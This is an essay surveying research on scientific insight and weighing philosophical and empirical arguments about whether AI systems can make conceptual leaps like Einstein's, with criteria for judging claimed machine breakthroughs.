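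The team scanned 13 people, and 12 showed more activity after insight solutions in one part of the right temporal lobe, which other studies link to connecting distantly related words. In a second experiment, with 19 new people, electrodes on the scalp recorded a burst of fast electrical activity over the same area about 0.3 seconds before the button press, on insight trials only. About a second before that came a burst of slower waves at the back of the head, which the team interpreted as the brain damping visual input so that a weak idea could gain strength. The right temporal area was also active when people first read the words. In earlier experiments, people read the solution to a puzzle they hadn't solved faster than an unrelated word, so part of their mind was already close to the answer.

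It is less clear how much of this holds for creative thinking in general. *A review of EEG, ERP, and neuroimaging studies of creativity and insight* concludes that creative thought does not depend on any single brain region and is not especially associated with the right side. It finds the insight studies more consistent than the rest, but they point to different areas, near the front of the brain. Brain stimulation gives some evidence about causes. According to *Illumination Onset*, a theoretical paper from 2026, people solved more word puzzles with insight when researchers applied fast electrical stimulation over the right temporal lobe.

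Word puzzles take about ten seconds, and a mathematical proof takes rather longer. Tabatabaeian and colleagues filmed mathematicians alone at their blackboards, working on problems from the Putnam competition, an undergraduate contest so hard that the median score is usually zero or one out of 120. They noted every time a mathematician's attention moved from one formula or diagram to another, 4,653 times in 14 sessions, and every exclamation such as "Oh I see!", of which there were 27. They then measured how surprising each move was, given what the mathematician had just been doing:

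surprisal = −log₂ (probability of this move, given recent moves)

Less probable moves score higher, so a move with a probability of one half scores 1 and a move with a probability of one in eight scores 3. Before an insight, the moves became less predictable. The team takes this as a sign that the old understanding was weakening, just as some physical systems fluctuate more before they shift to a new state. Scientific American raises the possibility that frustrated mathematicians instead started searching around the board and found the connection that way. On both explanations, a change began before the insight, even though the insight felt sudden.

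### Setting a problem aside

Poincaré's story suggests that taking a break from a problem helps people solve it, an effect psychologists call incubation. *Does incubation enhance problem solving?*, a 2009 meta-analysis of 117 studies by Sio and Ormerod, found that people who put a problem aside and returned to it did better by about 0.3 standard deviations on average. This means that someone who took a break would do better than someone who did not about 58 times in 100. The benefit was larger for tasks that involve coming up with many different ideas than for insight puzzles.

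The results partly fit Poincaré's account. Breaks helped more after longer periods of work, and less when people did demanding tasks during them. On word puzzles, doing an easy task during the break helped more than resting. These findings don't settle why breaks help. The mind may keep working on the problem unconsciously, or the solver may forget a wrong approach and start afresh, which requires no unconscious reasoning. The breaks in these experiments are also much shorter than the weeks and months in the famous stories.

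### Whether the feeling of certainty deserves trust

Answers that come by insight are usually right, and are right more often than answers worked out step by step. Salvi, Bricolo and colleagues (2016) found this in all four experiments in *Insight solutions are correct more often than analytic solutions*, which used word and picture puzzles. Otto, in *Trust Your Aha! Moments, Experiments Show They're Probably Right*, reports that 94 per cent of insight answers to the word puzzles were correct, against 78 per cent of step-by-step answers. On picture puzzles, the figures were 78 and 42 per cent. *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Multiply-Constrained Problem Solving* found the same pattern in a much larger sample of over 400 people, though accuracy was lower. In that sample, 63 per cent of insight answers to word puzzles were correct, against 38 per cent of the others.

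Salvi and colleagues explain this by the deadline. A person working step by step has partial results and can turn them into a guess when time runs out. An insight arrives whole or not at all, so someone waiting for one tends to run out of time instead of answering wrongly, which is what they found. Insight's advantage in accuracy may therefore have little to do with its being a better way of thinking, since some of it comes from people working step by step who guess in the last few seconds.

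The feeling of insight can also affect judgments it has no bearing on. Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues (2020), in *The dark side of Eureka*, had 300 people judge factual statements while solving anagrams. Solving the anagram made a statement seem truer even when it was false, especially when people felt an "aha". Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues (2022), in *Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true*, found the same effect with claims that nobody can prove. Participants read "Free will is a powerful ____", unscrambled "oinliusl" into "illusion", and rated the claim from 1 (definitely false) to 12 (definitely true). Ratings averaged 7.2 after an "aha" and 6.4 without one, and a second sample of 1,500 people gave nearly the same result.

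Those averages alone might mean only that people report an "aha" more readily for claims they already like. The next experiment addressed this by assigning people at random. When the anagram completed the claim, the average rating was 6.94. When ten seconds passed between the anagram and the claim, it was 5.98, about the same as when people rated claims before solving anything. Many participants were excluded from the analysis because they solved no anagrams or never felt an "aha", so the size of the effect is uncertain, but its direction is fairly clear.

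Other researchers have found that insights can be wrong. In *Eliciting false insights with semantic priming*, people studied related words and then tried to solve anagrams that looked like another word on the same theme. Many had an "aha" for the wrong solution. In *Insight predicts subsequent memory via cortical representational change and hippocampal activity*, Becker, Sommer and Cabeza (2025) asked 31 people to identify objects in blotchy black-and-white images. Forty per cent of the wrong answers came with a strong feeling of insight. So although Poincaré's certainty on the omnibus was decent evidence that he was right, he still needed to check.

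### A special process or ordinary thinking

Psychologists have disagreed for about a century over what produces these experiences. Gestalt psychologists in early twentieth-century Germany compared insight to the way an ambiguous drawing suddenly flips. In their view, the solver starts with a misleading picture of the problem, gets stuck, and then sees it reorganized. In modern versions of this view, the solver unconsciously either drops an assumption that the problem never stated or breaks a familiar pattern into parts and regroups them.

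Becker and colleagues found some direct support for this. They compared the pattern of activity in visual areas of the brain half a second after an image appeared with the pattern when the person pressed the button. In two of the six areas, the pattern changed more when the insight was stronger. Five days later, the odds of remembering an object were also about twice as high if the person had recognized it with strong insight.

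Robert Weisberg, a psychologist at Temple University, thinks creative ideas come from ordinary thinking: remembering, comparing, reasoning and building on what one already knows. Weisberg (2020) treats leaps of insight as a challenge to this view, because if creativity depended on them, analytic thinking would have little to do with it. His early evidence came from the nine-dot puzzle, which asks people to join a square of nine dots with four straight lines without lifting the pencil. The supposed insight is that the lines may go outside the square, but when Weisberg and Joseph Alba told people this in 1981, most still failed. If a single mental block had caused the difficulty, removing it should have been enough. Metcalfe and Wiebe mention the reply that a puzzle can need several further steps as well as an insight.

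Weisberg has also looked for the ordinary sources of famous discoveries. For example, James Watson and Francis Crick guessed that DNA was a helix partly because Linus Pauling had just shown that parts of proteins are helices, and they built models because Pauling had. Their first model, which had three strands, was wrong, and they corrected it when others pointed out its errors.

Both sides may well be right about different occasions. *Insight problem solving is not that special* finds that people usually solve insight puzzles analytically and occasionally do so in the way the Gestalt psychologists described. But this dispute matters less to the leap argument than it seems to, because the special process, in which the mind automatically regroups the parts of a problem, is also a proposed mechanism that researchers can test in a scanner.

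### Blind variation and selection

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, argued in 1960 that all gains in knowledge, including creative ideas, need a way of producing variations, a consistent way of selecting among them, and a way of keeping the ones selected. Evolution works this way, and Campbell thought Poincaré's colliding ideas did too. He called the variation "blind", meaning that a thinker's chance of producing an idea does not depend on whether it will turn out to be right, and that a failed attempt does not indicate which way to go next. Variation can be blind in this sense even if some ideas are more likely than others.

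Campbell acknowledged that people often search with foresight, but he argued that this foresight came from earlier blind trials and that anyone going beyond what is already known must search blindly. This is very close to the claim that existing knowledge cannot lead to a great discovery. Campbell drew the opposite conclusion from it, however, because blind trial and selection is a highly mechanical procedure.

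The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton extended the theory to whole careers. He argued that a scientist's chance of success per paper stays roughly constant, so the scientists with the most successes are mostly those who write the most papers. If one paper in fifty is important, someone who writes 50 has a 64 per cent chance of at least one important paper, and someone who writes 200 has a 98 per cent chance. A constant success rate is compatible with blindness but doesn't establish it, because a scientist who chose every project shrewdly could also have a constant rate, but a higher one.

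Critics mostly object to the word "blind". Robert Sternberg argued that creative people are good at choosing which directions to try. Kepler is a clear case against Campbell's strict definition, because he used his errors to decide what to try next. A circular orbit put Mars too far out at the sides, and a narrow oval put it too far in by about the same amount, so he looked halfway between them and found the right ellipse. Simonton came to treat blindness as a matter of degree, which makes the theory easier to believe but much harder to refute.

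Another objection is that people develop unfinished ideas rather than select among finished ones. *The Making of a Creative Worldview* (2018) describes a person returning repeatedly to one idea, which changes each time because the person sees it in a new context. Insight would then be unpredictable for a different reason: a mind near a tipping point can reorganize itself after a tiny disturbance, as a sandpile sometimes collapses after one more grain. If so, most reorganizations should be small and a few very large, and the large ones need no special trigger.

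### Discoveries made more than once

In 1858 Kekulé and the Scottish chemist Archibald Couper independently proposed the theory of chemical structure, according to Rocke. The sociologist Robert Merton thought such independent discoveries were the normal pattern in science. In the early 1960s he and Elinor Barber examined 264 multiple discoveries, of which 179 involved two people, 51 three, and the rest more. He argued that when a discovery has a single author, it is often because rivals gave up after somebody else published. In his view, a genius is someone who alone makes many discoveries that a number of other people would have made between them. In 400 of Lord Kelvin's papers, he found at least 32 discoveries that other scientists had also made.

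A simple model helps to show what these counts mean. Suppose that many people are able to make each discovery, that they work independently, and that each has a small chance. The number who succeed then follows a Poisson distribution with some average μ, and the ratio of discoveries with two authors to those with three is 3/μ. Merton's ratio of 179 to 51 gives μ of about 0.85. At that value:

- 43 per cent of the discoveries within reach are made by nobody;
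- of those that somebody makes, 63 per cent have only one discoverer.

So most discoveries could be made by only one person even if someone else could have made each of them. Under the same model, a large share of the discoveries within reach would go unmade for some time, which goes against the idea that discoveries are inevitable. These percentages are illustrative, because Merton's list is not a random sample and has more cases with five or six discoverers than the model predicts.

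It is harder to decide when two people have made the same discovery. Kuhn looked at twelve scientists whom historians credit with some part of the conservation of energy and concluded that no two of them had said the same thing. Felix Klein often appears as Poincaré's rival in discovering the functions from the omnibus story, but the encyclopedia entry *Poincaré, Jules Henri* describes him as "miles behind from the start". Sometimes people notice the resemblance only later. *Convergent Discovery of Critical Phenomena Mathematics Across Disciplines* (2026) describes how researchers in at least six fields, including physics, cardiology and finance, developed essentially the same mathematics for predicting sudden breakdowns over nine decades. Most of them did not know of each other's work.

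People sometimes reach the same conceptual breakthrough independently at about the same time. János Bolyai and Nikolai Lobachevsky published non-Euclidean geometry within a few years of each other, and Gauss had worked out much of it privately. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both arrived at natural selection, and both said that reading Thomas Malthus on population had helped. General relativity is more likely to have depended on one person. David Hilbert was close behind Einstein in finding the final equations in 1915, but he had taken the problem from Einstein. Still, if great ideas had no connection with what people already knew, two people would be very unlikely to have the same one within a few years of each other.

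### What the solver cannot report

In 1931 the psychologist Norman Maier hung two strings from a ceiling, too far apart for a person to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. The solution is to fix a weight to one string and swing it. When people were stuck, Maier brushed against a string as if by accident and set it moving. Many of them soon found the solution and said they had not noticed any hint. Laukkonen, Schooler and Tangen (2018) describe this experiment and later ones in which researchers flashed the solution too briefly for anyone to be aware of it. In some cases this made people up to five times as successful. In *Where Does Eureka Come From?*, true hints that people could not report raised by a factor of 1.87 the odds that a correct solution would feel like an insight.

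Here the experimenter knows what prompted the idea, but it seems to the solver to have come from nowhere. We should expect ideas to seem unexplained whenever the process that produces them runs outside awareness, so Poincaré's impression that nothing had prepared the way for his idea is poor evidence that nothing had. He had spent weeks on the functions, and he knew non-Euclidean geometry.

Defenders of the leap are right that much of insight is not reasoning, if reasoning means taking steps that a person can state and defend. It may instead be the mind's memory for associations settling into a new arrangement. But for the leap argument to work, "unreasonable" must mean that no rule-governed process produced the idea, and a thinker's inability to describe a process does not show that there was none.

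The experiments also have a limit that helps the defenders' case. A psychologist who sets a puzzle has to know the answer, and the answer is usually something the solver already knows, such as the word "apple". Even the Putnam problems have published solutions. Nobody has recorded the brain activity or blackboard work of a person forming a concept that no one had before, so it is an extrapolation to claim that such concepts come about in the same way as answers to puzzles.

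## The argument that statistical systems cannot make the leap

Nobody has shown that scientific leaps happen without an underlying process, so critics of AI have to name something that people have and machines lack. They have proposed a body, a willingness to believe an idea before the evidence supports it, membership in a scientific community, and a kind of mathematical insight that no computer could have. A reply to one of these arguments often does not answer the others.

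### General relativity and the missing error

Zahavy builds his case on general relativity because the data gave Einstein almost no reason to look for it. Newton's theory treats the mass that resists a push and the mass that gravity pulls on as equal, and experimenters had confirmed this to one part in a billion. The theory's one known failure was in Mercury's orbit, whose closest point to the Sun shifts over time. Astronomers could not explain about 43 arcseconds of this shift per century, or one degree in roughly 8,400 years. Leverrier, who had inferred Neptune's existence from a similar discrepancy, blamed an unseen planet near the Sun, which astronomers called Vulcan.

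The argument then runs as follows:

1. A system that learns from data changes when its predictions miss. Newton's theory hardly ever missed, so such a system would have kept it, perhaps adding a planet like Vulcan.
2. Deduction cannot supply a theory's axioms, because deduction starts from them.
3. Einstein therefore found his axioms in a third way, abduction, and he did it by simulating bodily experience. In 1907 he imagined a man falling from a roof, who feels no weight. He also imagined a physicist in a closed box accelerating through empty space, who sees dropped objects fall just as they do on Earth. He concluded that gravity and acceleration are locally the same thing, which physicists call the equivalence principle.
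4. Language models handle words about falling without any experience of it.
5. So language models cannot produce axioms like Einstein's.

Zahavy concedes that a model that started from the physical assumptions Einstein had in 1915 could plausibly derive general relativity and work out Mercury's orbit from it. He also thinks current systems could in principle find the mistake that delayed Einstein and Grossmann by two years, by testing which assumptions to drop. His argument therefore depends almost entirely on how Einstein arrived at the equivalence principle.

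Premise 1 is true of a program that fits curves to planetary positions. But developers fit a language model to text, and the physics writing of 1907 contained a serious problem for Newton's law of gravity that had nothing to do with Mercury. The law gives the force between two bodies from their distance apart at a given moment. Under special relativity, observers in relative motion disagree about which distant events happen at the same moment, so the law no longer gives a single answer. A reasoner can find this conflict by comparing the two theories, without any new measurement. Zahavy accepts that an AI system could notice a contradiction of this kind, much as a program finds a bug in code. He even classes the idea of a field theory of gravity, modelled on James Clerk Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism, as a deduction. He replies that finding a fault is easier than repairing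 it.

He is right that the clash could be resolved in more than one way. In 1912 the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström published a theory of gravity that obeyed special relativity and predicted that gravity does not bend light. It was a reasonable theory, though Eddington's measurements of starlight later counted against it. But Nordström developed it by adapting Newton's equation, without considering a falling observer, so the clash was enough to start a search and produce at least one good candidate.

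The equality of the two masses was also a clue. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Adam Brown*, Einstein was looking for the principle behind this coincidence. Nothing in Newton's theory requires the two masses to be equal, and physicists had added the equality as a rule. A system has no reason to question a rule that works if it only reduces its errors, but it does if it also looks for assumptions it can do without. Zahavy anticipates this and replies that a theory's simplicity often becomes clear only afterwards. Einstein's route led through equations that he abandoned and that were messier than Newton's, so a system that insisted on a simpler theory at every step would have given up. This is a good objection to a system that never accepts a temporary loss, but chess programs routinely give up a piece to win the game later.

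### Whether the leap needs a body

The claim that Einstein's body supplied the axiom is weaker than it looks. Newton had already shown, in a corollary to his laws of motion, that bodies accelerating equally in the same direction move relative to one another as if no force acted on them. The falling man's weightlessness therefore follows from Newton's mechanics. Einstein's new step was to extend this result from mechanics to all of physics, including light.

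No sensation could have told him that. Light crosses a box three metres wide in a hundred-millionth of a second. If it falls like everything else, in that time it drops by

½ × 9.8 m/s² × (10⁻⁸ s)² ≈ 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ m

which is less than the width of a proton. Imagining the fall may well have helped Einstein to see the problem clearly, but the new axiom was a bold generalisation to things nobody can feel.

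Zahavy's remedy is a simulated world in which a program can act, and he points to Google DeepMind's Genie as an early example. *Grounding LLMs in Scientific Discovery via Embodied Actions* (2026) describes a similar system, EmbodiedAct, which lets a language model act inside physics simulators and observe the results as the simulation runs. Engineers may therefore be able to fix the lack of a body, but it is less clear that doing so would help here. In a simulator that runs on Newton's laws, with light travelling in straight lines, a program could drop any number of boxes and never see light bend.

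In *Abduction Without a Body?*, Michael Farmer (2026) disputes the premise. He takes the critics to mean that a reasoner needs continuous physical contact with the world while reasoning to form scientific hypotheses. He agrees that bodies are useful, and that people with bodies invented the notations models learn from. But he thinks a change of representation can replace that contact by making visible a structure that was hard to see. For example, physicists in several fields draw certain quantities as short lines without arrowheads, because these quantities look the same after half a turn. Someone who knows no shared vocabulary for two such fields might still notice that their drawings match.

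Farmer's evidence is a session with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 10 July 2026. He showed it a diagram of a model of gravitational-wave memory, the lasting displacement that a passing gravitational wave leaves behind. He asked it to search the web for images that looked similar and to examine their sources for possible improvements to the model. Claude remarked that part of the diagram followed the drawing style of weak-lensing maps, which show how matter slightly distorts the images of galaxies behind it. It then proposed that the equations at the centre of the memory model are equivalent to a standard method for mapping that matter. Both break a pattern on a sphere into components numbered ℓ = 0, 1, 2 and so on. Apart from differences of scaling, the underlying mathematics multiplies each component by

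(ℓ − 1) × ℓ × (ℓ + 1) × (ℓ + 2)

This is 24 for ℓ = 2 and 120 for ℓ = 3, but zero for ℓ = 0 and ℓ = 1, so both methods lose the same two components.

Farmer acknowledges the weaknesses of this case. He suggested the search strategy himself, the diagram contained labels and equations, and he cannot rule out that something carried over from earlier sessions. The same workflow produced both the idea and the checks. He claims only that his search did not find the equivalence, not that it is new. He has designed a test with thirty diagrams, some of them decoys, but has not reported results.

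Even if the session counts as abduction, it doesn't address the hardest part of Zahavy's claim. Claude guessed that two existing structures were the same, which a mathematician with both sets of equations can prove or refute. Nobody in 1907 could have proved the equivalence principle from accepted physics, so Einstein had to assume it and wait for the evidence.

Balani and Panda (2026) suggest in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* that the equivalence principle may be an identity of Farmer's kind, since it treats two sorts of mass as one quantity. They also report a reply by the researcher Yong Zheng-Xin, who points out that Richard Feynman later reached Einstein's equations by asking how a massless particle that carries gravity would have to behave. This derivation was mostly deduction and needed no falling observer. Einstein could not have taken this route in 1907 because it relies on quantum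 field theory, which did not yet exist, but Feynman's derivation shows that the equations can be reached without bodily imagination.

Balani and Panda's main counterexample is Max Planck, who proposed in 1900 that matter exchanges radiation energy only in units proportional to frequency:

E = hν

Planck's quantum is a good example of a leap without bodily simulation, since nobody can feel a quantum. Their history is less reliable. They present Planck as reacting to the "ultraviolet catastrophe", the prediction from classical physics that a hot body should radiate infinite energy. According to historians of physics, he was responding to new infrared measurements that did not fit the formula he had been defending. He found a formula that did fit, then searched for a justification and arrived at the energy units. Because data prompted his work, his case is easier for a data-fitting system than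 Einstein's.

Their own diagnosis is that a system can produce a new axiom only if it incurs a physical penalty for its errors, and a larger penalty for larger errors. They prove that the spread of a language model's next-token probabilities depends only on its weights, temperature setting and input, and conclude that the spread cannot reflect whether a problem is unfamiliar. That doesn't follow, because familiar and unfamiliar problems are different inputs. They do have some evidence that the spread fails to reflect difficulty in practice. In experiments by Ahmed Gamal Eldin, it barely changed for the largest of three Llama models while accuracy fell from 100 to 17 per cent. But a system with a verifier discards wrong candidates however confident the model was. Also, nobody has shown that scientists give up bad theories because the theories use more energy.

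### Belief ahead of the evidence

In *Theory Is All You Need*, the management scholars Felin and Holweg argue that AI systems are backward-looking and imitative because they match their beliefs to past data. New knowledge, they say, often begins when somebody believes something that the data do not yet support, which they call a data-belief asymmetry. People can sustain such a belief because they have a theory of why the thing should work. They use the theory to choose experiments, which produce data that nobody had before. On this view, a system that learns only from existing data never reaches the experiments that would produce new data.

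Their main example is heavier-than-air flight. In October 1903 an editorial in the New York Times suggested that a working flying machine might take one to ten million years. The Wright brothers flew on 17 December that year. A system that had read only expert and press opinion up to that autumn would probably have called their project hopeless.

But the Wrights' belief in heavier-than-air flight went only moderately beyond the evidence, even though it went far beyond what newspapers thought possible. Birds were heavier than air and flew. George Cayley had separated the problem of lift from the problem of thrust about a century before the Wrights, and Otto Lilienthal had made some two thousand glides in the 1890s. The Wrights also paid closer attention to data than their critics did. When their gliders lifted less than published tables led them to expect, they built a small wind tunnel in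 1901 and tested well over a hundred wing shapes.

It is also possible to act on an idea without believing it. If p is the probability that an idea works, V its value if it does, and c the cost of trying it, the trial is worth making when

p × V > c

Suppose an idea has a 2 per cent chance of success, would be worth 1,000 if it worked, and would cost 5 to try. Its expected value is 20, which exceeds the cost, so a system should try it even if it thinks the idea is almost certainly false. A system that can choose what to test therefore does not need data-belief asymmetry to run bold experiments.

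Felin and Holweg could reply that the decision now depends on p. A model that takes its estimate from pessimistic experts may put p at one in a million, and the calculation would then favor not trying. They would be right that it takes a causal theory to raise the estimate. The Wrights could divide flight into three problems, lift, thrust and control, and see that other people had made progress on the first two. But this reasoning is fairly ordinary, and nothing in a language model's construction prevents it from writing an argument of this kind.

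Much of their evidence concerns how efficiently children and models learn language. They calculate that a child hears about 36.5 million words by the age of five, while the training data for the latest models of early 2024 contained some 13 trillion tokens, roughly 350,000 times as many. This difference makes it unlikely that children and models learn language in the same way, but it has little bearing on which of them can have a new idea.

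The models they describe also came before reasoning models trained with rewards, whose answers follow human writing less closely. There is some evidence that this matters. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), where 6,749 scientists rated AI-written ideas, reasoning models explored a wider range of ideas than other models.

### Language, community and tacit knowledge

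The sociologist Harry Collins has spent 45 years among the physicists who look for gravitational waves. He thinks AI researchers go wrong by looking for intelligence in the brain, when it belongs to groups. Nobody spoke English before there was a group of English speakers, and no individual controls where the language is going. In September 2026, days after OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, Collins, in *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, applied this to science. His reasoning is roughly this:

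1. Scientists at the frontier meet things they have no words for, and have to settle what to look for and what counts as a result.
2. They settle this together, inventing language as they go, and a newcomer learns the language only by immersion in the group.
3. AI systems work from language that such groups have already produced.
4. So an AI system cannot make a genuine scientific discovery unless it takes part in a community of practising scientists.

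Collins accepts that machines make discoveries in what he calls closed spaces, such as chess, mathematical problems and protein folding, where people have already fixed the entities and the rules. He calls molecular biology a "hypernormal" science, in which researchers agree about nearly everything and mostly lack the resources to work through the remaining puzzles. Kepler, by contrast, had to decide which observations to trust before he could find a law in them.

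The best reply to Collins comes from his own account of science. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, write that a new insight can come from "anything from individual brilliance to chance", and also list eccentricity and craziness. On their account, the scientific community argues over these ideas and refines the ones that survive. If so, turning an idea into knowledge takes a group, but having the idea does not, and a machine could propose ideas that human scientists then dispute, name and adopt. Collins might answer that a proposal nobody has taken up is not yet a discovery. That is a reasonable use of the word, but it also implies that a solitary human can't make a discovery.

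Collins's second argument uses Polanyi's idea of tacit knowledge, that we know more than we can put into words. He once sent a group of gravitational-wave physicists a paper by a physics professor, who argued that the standard detectors could not work. The physicists thought it competently written but decided not to follow it up, because they had never heard of the author or the journal, the citations circled among a few names, and they recognised a familiar type of anti-relativity paper. Collins and Thorne say that physicists learn to make such judgments mainly by talking in small groups that trust one another, and language models take no part in those conversations. A model has only the written record, where a new idea starts with no support because nobody has written about it yet.

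These physicists could state most of their reasons, though, and a program could check several of them, such as the author's record and who cites whom. The skill also tends to keep radical ideas out, and one of the physicists acknowledged the risk of missing "an unknown Einstein". Tacit judgment of this kind saves a field a lot of time, which matters when AI systems can generate papers by the thousand, but it is an unlikely source of leaps.

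Collins and Thorne also suggest that language models seem to get cleverer mostly because people write more, or because developers add corrections by hand. In 2023 ChatGPT failed an altered version of the Monty Hall problem, a probability puzzle, and later models passed once the altered version had become familiar. This explanation is plausible for a single famous puzzle, but it cannot explain the large gain in contest mathematics that DeepSeek's R1-Zero made through reward training, which involved no new human writing about the problems.

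Their laser example is more persuasive. When researchers were first learning to build a certain high-voltage carbon dioxide laser, many worked from circuit diagrams and put its heavy capacitor on the bench, which seemed natural, but the laser would not work. People who had spent time with a successful group copied how it mounted the capacitor, upside down above the top electrode, and their lasers could work. That position shortened the connecting wire, and a long wire holds back the sudden pulse of current that the laser needs. Some builders got it right without understanding why, and nobody could have found the reason in the diagrams.

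The physicists Iulia Georgescu and Narayanamurti generalise the point in *Can AI Make Scientific Breakthroughs?* They argue that publications contain only a small part of what scientists know. One database lists about 170 million publications, and they estimate that slightly less than half are available to AI developers through open access or deals with publishers. Other knowledge is in notebooks, manuals and technical reports, and a great deal is never recorded, especially what people tried without success. A model trained on papers therefore learns what worked but little about what failed.

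Georgescu and Narayanamurti think much of this gap can be closed. Laboratories could record their failures, film their procedures and let robots practise at the bench as doctoral students do. A robot that could build lasers and vary the layout would find the capacitor trick by trial and error. Reasoning models also fail often in training, since many of their attempts at hard questions are wrong. But those failures come only on questions whose answers a program can check quickly, whereas a failed attempt in a laboratory may take weeks. Georgescu and Narayanamurti note that mathematics, where AI has done best, is among the most formalised and best documented disciplines. The argument from tacit knowledge is therefore most convincing as a prediction that AI will succeed sooner in mathematics than in experimental science.

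### Gödel's theorem and mathematical insight

The oldest of these arguments is about mathematics, and it is the only one that would apply to every possible computer. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules exact enough that a program can list everything they prove. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed how to construct, for any such system F that includes basic arithmetic, a sentence G that amounts to "F does not prove G". If F proved G, F would contradict itself. So if F is consistent, it does not prove G, which means G is true.

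The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas turned this into an argument about minds in 1961:

1. Suppose that some machine could establish exactly the mathematical truths that a human mathematician can. Its results are then the theorems of some formal system F.
2. F does not prove its own sentence G.
3. The mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true.
4. So the mathematician can establish something that the machine cannot, and no machine is equivalent to a human mathematician.

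The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He concluded that mathematical understanding is not computable, and guessed that the brain uses a physical process that no computer can simulate. Zahavy says that these books drew him into the subject. He was struck by Penrose's observation that logic, more than new measurements, drove the discovery of relativity. That emphasis on logic fits slightly awkwardly with Zahavy's own theory of bodily simulation.

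The standard reply, which Hilary Putnam made in 1960, disputes step 3. Gödel's reasoning shows only that *if* F is consistent, then G is true, and F itself can prove that conditional statement. To drop the "if", the mathematician has to know that F is consistent. Gödel's second theorem shows that a consistent F cannot prove this about itself. Mathematicians feel safe assuming that a short list of familiar axioms is consistent. But the F in this argument is a complete description of everything a human mathematician could ever establish. It would be enormously complicated, and there is no reason to think that anyone could tell by inspecting it that it is consistent. Experts have been wrong about much simpler systems. Gottlob Frege thought the axioms of his logic were secure until Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902 with a contradiction.

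Penrose's later version tries to avoid this. He supposes that a mathematician knows that F describes her and that her own reasoning is sound. She can then conclude that F is sound, and so reach a truth that F cannot prove. David Chalmers answered in 1995 that we should give up the assumption that she knows her own reasoning is sound, because it leads to a contradiction even if she is not a machine.

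The argument also assumes that the machine never makes mistakes, but mathematicians and language models both make them. Alan Turing said in a 1947 lecture that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent." A program that may be wrong can write down G, or the statement that F is consistent, adopt it as a new axiom, and withdraw it if problems appear. This step is mechanical, and Turing had studied long chains of such additions in 1939. The extended system has an unprovable sentence of its own, but a human who added axioms one at a time would be in the same position.

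In practice, the difficulty is knowing whether a new axiom is true. Lean can check what follows from an axiom, but not whether the axiom should be accepted. Set theorists who propose axioms beyond the usual ones cannot directly see whether they are true either, and argue largely from the results the axioms make possible.

### How far each argument reaches

The arguments differ in which machines they cover and in what they would stop those machines from doing.

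| Argument | Machines it covers | New proofs | New axioms or concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zahavy: no bodily simulation | Current language models; simulated worlds may remove the limit | Possible | Impossible in physics |
| Balani and Panda: error has no physical cost | Current language models, and other systems built the same way | Possible | Impossible in the physical sciences |
| Felin and Holweg: belief follows data | Systems that learn only from past data | Not their subject | Out of reach where the idea goes against the data |
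| Collins: no membership of a community | Systems that do not take part in scientific groups | Possible | Impossible until they take part |
| Georgescu and Narayanamurti: no tacit knowledge | Models trained on the written record | Possible | Harder, above all in laboratory science |
| Lucas and Penrose: insight is not computable | Every computer | Possible from fixed axioms | Machines cannot recognise some true axioms |

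Only Lucas and Penrose claim a limit on all machines, and that limit concerns truths that few scientists ever need. The others, who argue that AI could not produce a theory like general relativity, are talking about a particular kind of system, and most of them also describe what would have to change. None of them claims that a machine cannot prove a hard theorem from accepted axioms, so an AI system that settles a famous conjecture does not refute any of their arguments.

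## What would count as evidence either way

The oldest objection to machine discovery included no test that a machine could pass. In 1843, Ada Lovelace wrote notes on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never built. To guard against exaggerated ideas of its powers, she wrote that it had no pretensions to originate anything and "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform". She did expect it to influence science indirectly, because people would likely see mathematics in a new light when they recast it into a form the machine could handle.

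Turing (1950) answered two versions of this objection. The first is that a machine can never do anything really new. He replied that nobody can be certain their own original work was more than "the growth of the seed planted in him by teaching". The second is that a machine can never surprise us. He replied that machines often surprised him, mostly because he worked out what to expect from them in a hurried, slipshod way. He thought people underrate machines because they wrongly assume that anyone who learns a fact sees all its consequences at once. Working out those consequences can therefore tell us something new.

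A program can surprise people without discovering anything, however. Turing wrote a small program for the Manchester computer that took any sixteen-digit number and returned another. He defied anyone to predict its output, but nobody would call that output a discovery. His point about consequences also covers only new results, whereas the leap argument is about new premises.

### Five questions about a claimed breakthrough

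Anyone judging a machine's claimed breakthrough can ask more than whether it was surprising:

1. Is the result new to the world?
2. Was the idea absent from the texts the system learned from?
3. Did the idea come from the system or from the person guiding it?
4. Did it go against what experts believed?
5. Have other people taken up the concept?

Checking that a result is new requires searching the literature, because lists of open problems can be out of date. Thomas Bloom runs a website of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to Quanta Magazine, 111 of them moved from "open" to "solved" in 2024 and the first eight months of 2025, but mathematicians had solved some of these years earlier. Timothy Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician and Fields medallist, writes in *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro* (2026) that many early AI "solutions" to Erdős problems were answers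 the AI had found already in print. But by May 2026 he was reporting that ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had produced a piece of PhD-level research in about an hour, with no serious mathematical input from him.

Newness alone is also easy to achieve. A calculator that multiplies two fifty-digit numbers almost certainly gives a result that nobody has written down. Researchers have tried to measure newness automatically, for example by how far an idea lies from known ones in a neural network's internal map of a subject. Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, think such measures capture only a small part of scientific novelty. They add that using a language model to judge novelty introduces new biases, because it favors one particular notion of novelty.

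It is harder to establish whether the training texts already contained the idea, since developers rarely publish those texts. Champion's *Strong Novelty Regained* discusses an older form of this problem. Some philosophers of science held that a fact supports a theory more strongly if the theorist did not use it to build the theory. Historians can rarely tell what a theorist used, so Gardner proposed in 1982 to ask only what the theorist knew. The same rule works for a model if we count everything in its training texts as known. But a search could miss the idea if it appears there in other words or in another field's notation. Experimenters can instead train a historical model only on texts from before a chosen date, though later knowledge sometimes leaks in. Either method has to check for the idea itself rather than its ingredients, since Einstein had also read Newton and Maxwell.

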